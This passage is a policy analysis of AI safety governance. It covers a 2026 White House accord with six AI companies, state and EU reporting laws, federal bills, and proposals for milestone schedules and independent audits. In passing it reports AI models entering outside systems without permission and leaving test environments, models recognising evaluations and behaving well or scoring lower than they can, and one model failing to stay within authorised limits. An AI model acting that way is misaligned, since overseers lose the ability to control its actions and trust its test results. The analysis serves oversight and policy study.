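| Announce a roadmap and timeline for internal technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Clear for the announcement, absent for its contents | Anyone who can read it | The announcement itself |
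| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | Weak: no minimum stated | None named | None required |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | Clear: a meeting takes place | None named | None required |

All five items name a result and a date. The reported terms include no rule for changing a date, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. As of 4 December, no deadline had arrived, so there were no results to report.

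The wording for the board committees is softer than for the other four items. CNA (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the committees meet by the end of January. A company whose committee first met in March could say it had aimed for January, which would be hard to disprove. The softer wording is odd, because a meeting is probably the easiest of the five items to arrange.

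The committees are the closest thing the schedule has to a verifier. They are supposed to review whether each company is complying with the accord, presumably including the other four items. But they belong to the companies, and no company has to publish what its committee finds, so the public is in much the same position as when the Secretary of Energy vouches for his own department's plutonium pits. A board may still be a useful check on managers, since directors can ask for records that no outsider would see.

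### What the companies could finish without making a model safer

The most important distinction in the statement is between controls and plans for controls. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes more of this passage than other reports do. By 31 December, the companies are to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that monitor models' alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They must have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January, but neither date is a deadline for the controls to work.

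The companies' first milestone is thus partly a promise to publish more milestones. A roadmap with dated results, clear tests and a record of changes would supply most of what the December statement lacks, and six such roadmaps would let outsiders compare the companies. But a company could also satisfy the wording with a page of intentions for 2027. Anthropic already maintains a public roadmap and might need to do little more than add to it.

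The deadline for hiring auditors has a similar problem. A company can meet it by signing a contract on 31 December, but the statement gives no date for a first audit. The deadline also falls a month before the companies need to have minimum standards. An auditor hired early could help write better standards, but would later be judging a system it had helped design. The standards for the audits themselves are also unsettled. TNOnline reports that the companies stressed the importance of developing them and agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

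In the terms used for other programmes, forming a team is close to an activity milestone, while a roadmap and a set of standards are outputs. The statement also gives an intended outcome, that the controls should ensure models do not enter digital systems in unexpected ways, but it sets no date or measure for this. Companies were failing to achieve this outcome when they signed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its Claude models entering outside systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments.

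There is a good case for starting with modest steps, because a company needs an auditor before its controls can be audited, and four weeks is very little time for technical work. Short deadlines also give an early sign of which companies are taking part in earnest. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news outlet Semafor that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. It does, in the sense that from January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. A refusal to answer would be informative, though it wouldn't prove that the company had missed the deadline.

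A missed date may also have indirect consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would risk legal action. A company that admitted it was late would face much less risk. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the task force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Trump gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the companies' January deadline. It would be an obvious place to state which companies had kept their promises.

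### Government reviews before release

The accord followed a voluntary scheme that Trump set up by executive order in June 2026. The order asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order explicitly rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence, and that an earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days. The White House dropped plans to sign that draft because of concern that it would interfere with innovation.

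Outsiders can learn very little about how these reviews work. In August, administration officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the review framework, according to people who spoke to Semafor for *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies worried that firms outside the briefings would not take part because they knew too little about the framework. There may be security reasons for keeping test methods secret, as there are for nuclear weapons. But without a published framework, outsiders can't tell whether a developer submitted a model, whether it passed, or what passing means.

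### Reports required by American states

The states have gone further than Washington by making their rules law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risk, protect their model weights and use outside evaluators.

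When a company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report with a summary of its risk assessments. Large developers must separately send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. The public never sees these summaries directly. They are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer proposes to the office.

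SB 53 has a better rule for changes than most of the programmes described so far. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. A company can still weaken its promises, but the law makes it hard to do so quietly. The state's attorney general can also seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer doesn't follow its own framework.

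That last provision can turn a company's promise into a legal duty. If a framework said the company would complete a certain security test by June, missing that deadline could bring a penalty. The law may make frameworks more reliable but less ambitious, because a company that foresees the penalty has a reason to leave dated goals out of its framework and publish them in a separate document with weaker language.

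New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish an annual report. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

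Illinois's SB 315 requires annual safety audits from 2028, the duty closest to the accord's third layer. If the companies' voluntary auditors begin useful work in 2027, the law will make an existing practice mandatory. Otherwise, the required audits could be the first that some developers face.

In October 2026, California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This fills a gap in the accord, which lets a company hire any auditor it considers qualified.

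### Reports required in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the heaviest penalties. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission.

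The act leaves most of the practical detail to a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the act. Those that don't sign must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under the code, a developer writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, then assesses it at least once a year. The developer also submits a report on each model when it puts the model on the market, and updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The table compares these duties with those in California and New York.

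| Law | What goes to the authorities | Main deadlines | What the public can see | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | Every three months or another agreed interval; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Frameworks and release reports, with some redactions; a yearly anonymised summary of incidents from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
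| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Frameworks; a yearly report from the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act with its code | Frameworks, model reports and serious incidents | Model reports at release, with six-monthly updates for the most capable; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on type | Summaries, where publishing them helps to assess or reduce systemic risk | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

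For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum of 3 per cent would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum penalty of $1 million. But the Commission may fine less than its maximum, and a lawsuit by a state can embarrass a company whatever the sum.

The American laws make more information public than the European rules do. European regulators see more than the public does, so their system resembles a police patrol with good access. California combines both kinds of oversight, because researchers and journalists can check a published framework for changes while a state office receives confidential summaries. Neither arrangement guarantees that anyone will examine the reports carefully.

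### What counts as an incident

Whether a company must report an incident depends on how the rule defines one, just as whether a milestone has been met depends on its completion criterion. Suppose thieves copy a company's model weights in March 2027 and nobody has yet been hurt. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so the company should send an initial report within five days of learning about the theft. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so its 15-day reporting deadline would not yet apply.

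A similar gap may exist for models that break into other organisations' computers. California also requires reports when a loss of control over a model causes death or injury, when a catastrophic risk occurs (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident), or when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows greatly increased risk. A break-in that took the victim a week to repair might fit none of these. If the model had hidden what it was doing, the break-in could fall under the last, depending on the facts and how the developer interpreted them.

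This gives the developer considerable discretion, since it usually knows about the incident first and decides whether the definition applies. A low count in California's first yearly summary could mean that few serious incidents happened, that the definition excluded most of them, or that companies interpreted the definition narrowly. Inspectors had the same difficulty interpreting reports from English hospitals that said they had met their targets.

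A narrow definition has advantages. If every failed test counted, a small state office would receive thousands of reports and might overlook the few that mattered. Companies might also test less to have less to report. But incidents that do no harm are often the most useful to learn from. The foam that hit a booster rocket in October 2002 injured nobody, so a rule that required NASA to report only deaths would not have covered it.

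### Do these laws require safety results by a date?

The Californian, New York and European laws set deadlines for developers to deliver documents, and their recurring deadlines are for reviews, summaries and updates. None of the three sets a calendar date by which every developer must achieve a technical safety result, such as blocking a stated share of attacks on a model's filters or being able to detect stolen weights within an hour. The Illinois deadline is also for audits rather than safety results.

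The European rules come closest to requiring results. A developer of a model with systemic risk has a standing duty to reduce that risk and to protect the model adequately. Companies that sign the code also commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which works like a capability-triggered commitment. Each company defines what is acceptable but must explain its criteria to the AI Office, which can question them.

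The act also contains a conventional deadline. As adopted, it gave developers of models already on the market before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The deadline carries a penalty and covers substantive duties as well as paperwork, but it marks the end of a transition period and doesn't define a new level of safety.

Legislators had reasons to write the laws this way. A numerical requirement that looked demanding in 2025 could be trivial or impossible for the models of 2027 to meet, and researchers disagree about how to measure many of the risks. A duty to report can still work as models change because it doesn't depend on getting the technical answer right. But a developer could file every document on time while its safeguards fell further behind what its models could do. The regulator would find out only if the documents were candid and someone at the agency understood them.

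### Bills before Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as co-author. The bill would require developers to report incidents, conduct ongoing safety assessments and have independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, even if only the developer uses it internally.

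An emergency order is a much stronger consequence than a fine, but it depends on the Secretary learning of a risk in time, which the reports and audits make more likely. The possibility of an order also gives developers a reason to describe risks guardedly, since a frank report could lead the government to stop a product. Anthropic faced a similar incentive when its own policy could have forced it to pause.

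Trahan has been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties covering recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI largely without people. It would override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

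The American AI Security Act would give government officials a deadline for reviewing models before release. If they missed it, the developer could deploy anyway. Without a deadline, an agency could hold up a product for as long as it liked by doing nothing. Officials also have a reason to delay, because they are more likely to be blamed for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one.

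However, the rule would put the risk of a late review on the public. If an agency had enough staff to review ten models a year and received 15, five could be released without a finished review, even if they were the hardest to assess. By contrast, when the FDA missed a deadline, it risked losing fees, but the drug stayed off the market. The rule would also reward developers for submitting models at busy times and, unless the clock stopped while officials waited for information, for answering questions slowly.

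Other proposals deal more directly with what a developer must be able to do. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ted Lieu of California plans to push for the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. An inspector could test this by asking for a demonstration, so the requirement would be close to a true safety milestone if it had an effective date. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. No developer could meet that condition by making a safer model, because it depends on Congress and the president setting up the agency.

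### What the next Congress has signalled

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will control the 120th Congress from January 2027. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their clearest promise so far is to investigate. Democrats and outside groups have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Senator Ed Markey joked about subpoenas on election night.

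Congress could make up for some of the accord's weaknesses with subpoenas. The companies don't have to publish their auditors' contracts or the minutes of their board committees, but a congressional committee could demand both and ask what each auditor was allowed to see. The committee could then check, independently of the companies and the White House, whether the December deadlines were met, though only after the deadlines had passed and only while its members stayed interested.

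It is less clear who would do this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI but lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't stated a position. Several committees with overlapping roles might request the same documents without any of them tracking a company's dates from quarter to quarter. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and assess the causes of AI failures, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

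Passing new laws will be harder than opening investigations. Trump has resisted new safety rules, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto (290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate). Crowell & Moring sees openings where both parties are interested, but expects divided government to make any law's scope and timing uncertain. The accord gives both sides some common ground. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text, in which the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

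States may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and under Trahan's reported rewrite, states could still set stricter rules than Congress. A large developer could then face several sets of audits and incident deadlines, and would probably design its reporting around the strictest.

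## Could a milestone schedule govern frontier AI safety?

Nobody has yet tried to govern AI by setting deadlines for safety results and having an outsider check them. The laws in force set deadlines for documents, and the accord's first deadlines are mostly for hiring and planning. A stricter schedule could help even without new powers, but it would face problems that schedules for chemical weapons and plutonium pits mostly don't.

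### What a schedule could do well

The main argument for Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is that a public date can get departments to work together. Protecting model weights from theft, for example, takes effort from security engineers and data-centre staff, and researchers have to put up with slower systems. None of these groups gains much by going first.

Publication also makes false claims riskier. Anthropic removes some sensitive details from the public roadmap but gives the full version to its board and all full-time employees, so some of its staff would know if the company claimed to have finished something it hadn't.

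A schedule that covered several companies would allow comparison. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one developer commits to a measure, its rivals find it harder to call the measure impractical. Their scores suggest where this would help most. In governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them, the best practices from all twelve frameworks would together earn 75 per cent, but the median framework earned 20. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The accord's demand for an internal team looks trivial beside Anthropic's roadmap, yet it may be new to some developers. (A company may of course have auditors that its framework doesn't mention.)

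A milestone schedule would let legislators ask whether each signatory had met its milestones, without having to understand the technology. If five of the six signatories could show in February 2027 that their auditors had started work, the sixth could not easily claim that the task was impossible. Congress got a similar benefit from the pit law, which led NNSA to admit nine years before the deadline that it would miss it.

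### Why dates and capabilities drift apart

A company can meet an AI safety milestone on time and still be badly protected, because a filter that is strong enough for this year's models may be too weak for next year's. By contrast, a plutonium pit that meets the standard in 2026 will still be the right product in 2030.

A capability-triggered commitment deals with this by tying the safeguard to what the model can do. Holden Karnofsky set out the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay development or release if it needs more time to build them. In one of his examples, a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, so its developer would have to ensure that customers could not easily get that help.

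Stelling and colleagues describe a more exact version with two measurements. One indicates the risk, such as how many steps in making a pathogen a model can explain correctly. The other indicates how well a safeguard works, such as the share of dangerous requests a filter blocks. The developer sets a threshold for each, and when a model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguard has to meet the safeguard threshold. The developer should also show why this would keep the remaining risk acceptable, and should leave a margin for unexpected new abilities.

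Anthropic makes promises of this kind alongside its dated goals. One needs no date because it takes effect if Anthropic determines that its models could significantly help a moderately resourced team of experts make biological or chemical weapons that are far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic will then extend its existing protections to more uses of the models.

How much a slipped date matters depends on how fast models improve. One common measure is the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that this length was doubling roughly every four months, or about 122 days. The company's goal for a secure research environment slipped by 138 days, from 15 May to 30 September. Over that period, the length of task would grow by a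 factor of

2^(138/122) ≈ 2.2

Anthropic's slipped goal was only for a study, so the delay probably did little harm. The same delay could matter a great deal for a safeguard that a model's safety depended on. If engineers had designed that safeguard for models that could handle eight-hour tasks, it would arrive when models could handle tasks of about 17.5 hours.

The factor of 2.2 is a rough estimate. METR, which developed the measure, calls results above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and in this example the models would have passed that limit during the delay. METR's figure for 2019 to 2025 was a doubling about every seven months, which would give a factor of 1.6. A model that can do tasks twice as long also isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

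A milestone schedule can also fail when developers meet its deadlines, if AI improves faster than expected. Suppose a legislature sets a deadline one year ahead and expects the length of tasks that models can do to double every seven months. It would plan for models that can do tasks about 3.3 times as long as today's. If the length doubles every four months instead, models will be able to do tasks eight times as long, and a developer that meets the deadline will have built a safeguard designed for less capable models.

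Capability triggers have their own weakness, because someone must decide when a model has reached the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, while the company's staff found the same evidence more reassuring. A developer that would have to add costly safeguards also has a reason to interpret ambiguous results as showing that its model hasn't reached the threshold. Vague thresholds make this easier, and Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks relied on words such as "severe" without specifying how to measure severity.

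A schedule can reduce both problems by using both a date and a threshold as triggers. A developer could promise to have a safeguard working by 30 June 2027, or before it uses any model above a stated threshold, whichever comes first. The threshold would apply before the date if models improve faster than expected, and the date would apply even if people are still arguing about the threshold. The drawback is that some companies would build safeguards before they needed them, much as scarce money in the nuclear cleanup sometimes went to outdated milestones.

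The rule could also treat a threshold as reached whenever the verifier couldn't rule that out. This would give the developer a reason to reduce the uncertainty, which it is usually in the best position to do.

### Measuring safety

Inspectors could weigh the nerve agent a plant had destroyed, but nobody has a comparable measure of an AI model's safety. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the science of testing frontier models as unsettled. Models reach the top scores on standard tests, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can't cover changes made to a system after it is issued. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure results mean much outside the test setting.

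People who draft milestones tend to choose things they can count, such as a signed contract or a published plan. This isn't necessarily cynical. If nobody can agree on how to test whether controls work, a deadline for announcing them may be the only one that six companies will accept quickly.

Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs would not solve this. Passing an evaluation is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

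As a hypothetical example, suppose experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency. Their test detects the tendency nine times in ten if the model doesn't recognise the test. A harmless model always passes, and so does a dangerous model that recognises the test, because it behaves well during it.

| Share of tests a dangerous model recognises | Chance that the test exposes it | Chance that a model is dangerous after it passes |
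|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2% |
| Half | 45% | 12% |
| All | 0% | 20% |

In the first row, the chance that the model is dangerous and passes by luck is 2 per cent (a tenth of 20 per cent), and the chance that it is harmless and passes is 80 per cent. A model that passes therefore has a 2 in 82 chance of being dangerous. In the last row, the experts learn nothing from the pass. In every row, the developer has met the milestone "the model passes the test". Repeating the test would not help much if the model also recognised the repeats.

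A partial answer is to measure the safeguards around a model instead of the model's character. An auditor could try to steal a dummy file of weights, or tamper with some training records, and count how often the company's staff noticed. Anthropic's contest between automated and human jailbreakers is a public example of a countable safety result. These tests don't depend on a model behaving naturally when watched, except where the safeguard is itself an AI system.

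A company could meet a security milestone by detecting every theft in a drill and still train a model that deceives its users. When nobody can measure the important result, the multitask model suggests putting only light pressure on the measurable parts. For alignment, this might mean requiring a company to publish its tests and results without rewarding high scores.

### Who grades the companies?

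According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or assessors they choose. The most detailed proposal for changing this is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for outside experts with deep access to private information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards.

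Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second requires more private information, less trust in the company's statements and a wider review of risks across the organisation. They recommend the first as a baseline for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither that level nor the third is feasible yet. So even the best available audit under the December deadlines could miss deliberate deception by the company.

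Depending on the level, auditors might need to examine the inside of a model, its training process, records of how the company allocates computing power and the minutes of safety decisions, and to interview staff. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A forum post, *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, argues that no such agreement should be able to keep findings from a regulator. That seems a minimum, since a regulator can't act on a problem that the auditor isn't allowed to report.

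Goodhart's law applies to audits too, and Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They would let auditors choose their own measures rather than confirm tests the company had selected, and would protect the criteria against gaming. Auditors would also state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse if any of them stopped being true. This would suit a milestone schedule well, because a milestone met in January would no longer count as met once the company replaced the system the auditor had examined.

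Evaluators' financial dependence on AI companies is harder to fix. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's new laws on AI auditors, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares them with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to comply would have lost customers immediately, while the penalty for being wrong was years away and never large enough to threaten its survival.

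The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory insurance instead, because an insurer that has to pay for a disaster would want an honest inspection. But according to a 2026 article in Fortune, insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for assessing catastrophic AI risks. The article predicts that independent verification will create one. Mandatory insurance would therefore be easier to start if independent verification already existed, and vice versa. A simpler first step would be for a public body to assign the auditors and pay them from a fund that all the companies contribute to, so that no company could choose a lenient one.

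An independent auditor may also find a problem but have no power to act on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta. She has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote in September warned about capture, in which companies gain influence over the people meant to check them, and about "regulatory moats", rules that protect established firms from new competitors.

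New York City requires employers who rely heavily on automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to publish the results. City guidance says employers need not act on those results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that the law seems too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do.

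Rost uses a test from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which accountability requires that someone can see what an organisation did and that a competent body can make it explain itself and impose consequences. A published audit provides the information, and a congressional hearing can provide the questioning. Neither imposes consequences by itself, although the accord asks board committees to make sure that companies fix the problems auditors find.

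The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest developers. According to Amuse on X's newsletter article *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to retain a licensed verification organisation. That organisation would judge whether the developer's safety framework, if followed as written, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. This addresses a weakness in California's law, which can punish a company for breaking its own framework but does less about a framework that commits the company to very little. The newsletter, which opposes heavy regulation, raises the concern that too few organisations will qualify and that developers will have to wait for one. This concern is reasonable, and the bill would have GAO examine the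 market for assessors every year.

### What can a legislature threaten?

Congress can cut an agency's budget, but AI developers get most of their money from customers and investors, so a schedule for AI has less force than one for a government programme, though perhaps only slightly less. Cutting NNSA's budget for making too few pits would probably reduce production further, and the pit law sets no such penalty for missing a production target. Congress doesn't fund drug companies either, but they wait for the FDA because they can't sell a new drug without its approval.

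| Lever | What the developer loses by missing a milestone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Money | Small beside a large developer's revenue |
| Licence to operate | Permission to do business | So severe that a regulator may never use it |
| Government procurement | Public contracts | Little effect on a company that sells mainly to others |
| Compulsory insurance | Cheap cover, or any cover | Insurers can't yet price the risk |
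| Gate on training or release | Time | Pressure moves from the date to the test |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year. The publicity from a lawsuit might hurt more. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. A dispute over that could last longer than the model stays in use.

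Procurement has a modest reach, but it is promising because Congress can attach conditions to government contracts without regulating the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues propose including audit requirements in public purchasing, with stricter terms for uses such as health and defence. However, an agency that comes to depend on a model may waive the conditions, just as NASA had fewer choices once the shuttle was about to retire.

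Under an ordinary schedule, the date is fixed and people may weaken the work to meet it. A gate instead stops the developer from going ahead until it passes a test, even if that delays the date. Third Way, a Washington think tank, wants mandatory vetting of frontier models before release. It also notes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a budget of $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. Without enough staff, a gate would create a backlog, and developers would press officials to approve models without proper vetting.

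In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that developers commonly use: the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, controls would stop it even if it had the ability, or it is unlikely to try. The first argument gets weaker as models improve, so developers have to rely more on their controls or the model's intentions. Evidence for these two arguments is also the most undermined when models recognise tests.

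A gate before further training would cover dangers that a release gate misses, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. It would also be expensive, because a huge data centre could stand idle during the review. The developer would then have a strong incentive to write a persuasive safety case quickly, and reviewers may feel the same pressure that FDA staff felt near their deadlines.

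OpenAI has let safety test results override a planned release date. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because, in internal safety tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. NASA's managers faced a similar choice in 2002 and kept their date. But OpenAI chose the test, ran it and judged the result, so this was a voluntary decision that another company, or OpenAI under more pressure, could make differently. A legal requirement to pass such a test before release would need a verifier that the developer couldn't overrule.

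### Rewriting "hire an external auditor"

The accord's third layer shows how much a milestone can gain from better drafting. The White House statement paired the auditor with an internal team and gave both the same year-end deadline, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The table fills in all seven parts only for the auditor. Its new terms are suggestions that no government or company has adopted.

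| Part | Reported on 3 December | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The company hires an auditor | An auditor finishes a first audit of the company's safety controls, and the company deals with every serious finding |
| Completion criterion | A contract exists | The audit reaches the second assurance level and includes at least 40 planted faults chosen by the auditor. For each serious finding, the company shows the auditor a working fix or its board publishes a signed decision to accept the risk |
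| Date | 31 December 2026 | 30 June 2027, or before the company uses a model substantially more capable than its best model of 31 December 2026, whichever comes first |
| Verifier | None named | CAISI, which also assigns the auditor and pays it from a fund that the companies share |
| Public report | None required | A report within 30 days that lists the scope, any access refused, the faults caught and missed, and every finding with its fix or accepted risk; CAISI and Congress receive the full version |
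| Rule for changes | None | CAISI must approve a change before the date and publish the old terms, the new terms and the reason; nobody may change the criterion once an audit has begun |
| Consequence | None | The company may not use a substantially more capable model, even internally, until CAISI accepts the result |

Planted faults are the part most like a measured outcome, and testing with them is much more informative than a signed contract. The auditor might leave a forged entry in a training log, or have a model try to reach a forbidden network, and record whether the company's controls raised an alarm. If the controls caught all 40 faults, the true miss rate for faults of the same kind could still be as high as about 7 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

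A federal schedule could immediately copy the auditor independence rules in California's new laws. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company during the previous 12 months. The rules cover audits needed for compliance with state law, and nobody has to register as an auditor until 2029, though the governor has since brought some deadlines forward.

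Without a new law, the consequence in the last row would be another promise. Congress would have to turn it into a legal duty and give CAISI far more than $15 million to enforce it.

### How a company could still game it

A company that wanted to meet the new milestone with little effort would probably start by narrowing the audit. It could give the auditor a short list of well-maintained controls and leave out the weak ones, much as agencies shortened their lists of critical computers before 2000. The auditor should therefore write the list and publish what it leaves out. Even then, the auditor can't test a system it doesn't know about, and at the second assurance level it may not learn that the system exists.

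A developer could also get around the phrase "substantially more capable" by making small changes. It might release five updates, each only 15 per cent better than the last on some measure, and say that none was a substantial change, though together they would double the model's score. The rewritten version prevents this by comparing every model with the one from December 2026, as the amended Nunn-McCurdy law compares weapons costs with the original baseline. But the comparison still depends on measuring capability, and a developer could make a model look weaker by testing it without its best tools or with too little computing power. A model that detected the test could also score lower than it is able to, without being instructed to do so.

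The planted faults would become a weaker test as staff learned what to expect. Managers could also put extra people on watch during the audit, as English hospitals did when officials measured their waiting times. The auditor could make such special preparation expensive by planting the faults without warning over several months and changing their form each time. The controls would then have to work on ordinary days, so some of this "gaming" would be useful. The result still wouldn't show how well the controls handle attacks that neither the auditor nor the company had thought of.

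The criterion's largest gap is a deliberate one that lets a board accept a risk instead of fixing it. Some fixes are impractical, and an auditor might hesitate to call anything serious if every serious finding had to be fixed. NASA's reviewers used the same category, "accepted risk", to clear a shuttle for launch after foam had damaged the one before it. Under the new milestone, the board would have to sign and publish its decision, so directors would take more personal responsibility than those reviewers did. But the company would still meet the milestone if they accepted every finding. Limiting how many serious findings a board may accept would only encourage companies to argue about which ones were serious.

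Assigning auditors would stop a company from choosing a lenient one, but it wouldn't stop an auditor from hoping for a job at the company later. California's 12-month rule covers people who move from a company to an auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period in both directions, and the milestone should do the same. Auditors could still be captured more gradually, because only a few organisations have the skills for this work and their staff share friends, conferences and former employers with the people they audit.

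The milestone binds only the six signatories, so a seventh developer could train a dangerous model without breaking any promise. A signatory could also move work to a foreign subsidiary unless the rule covered affiliates. A law could fairly easily include affiliates, but it could bind other developers only if they were within its jurisdiction.

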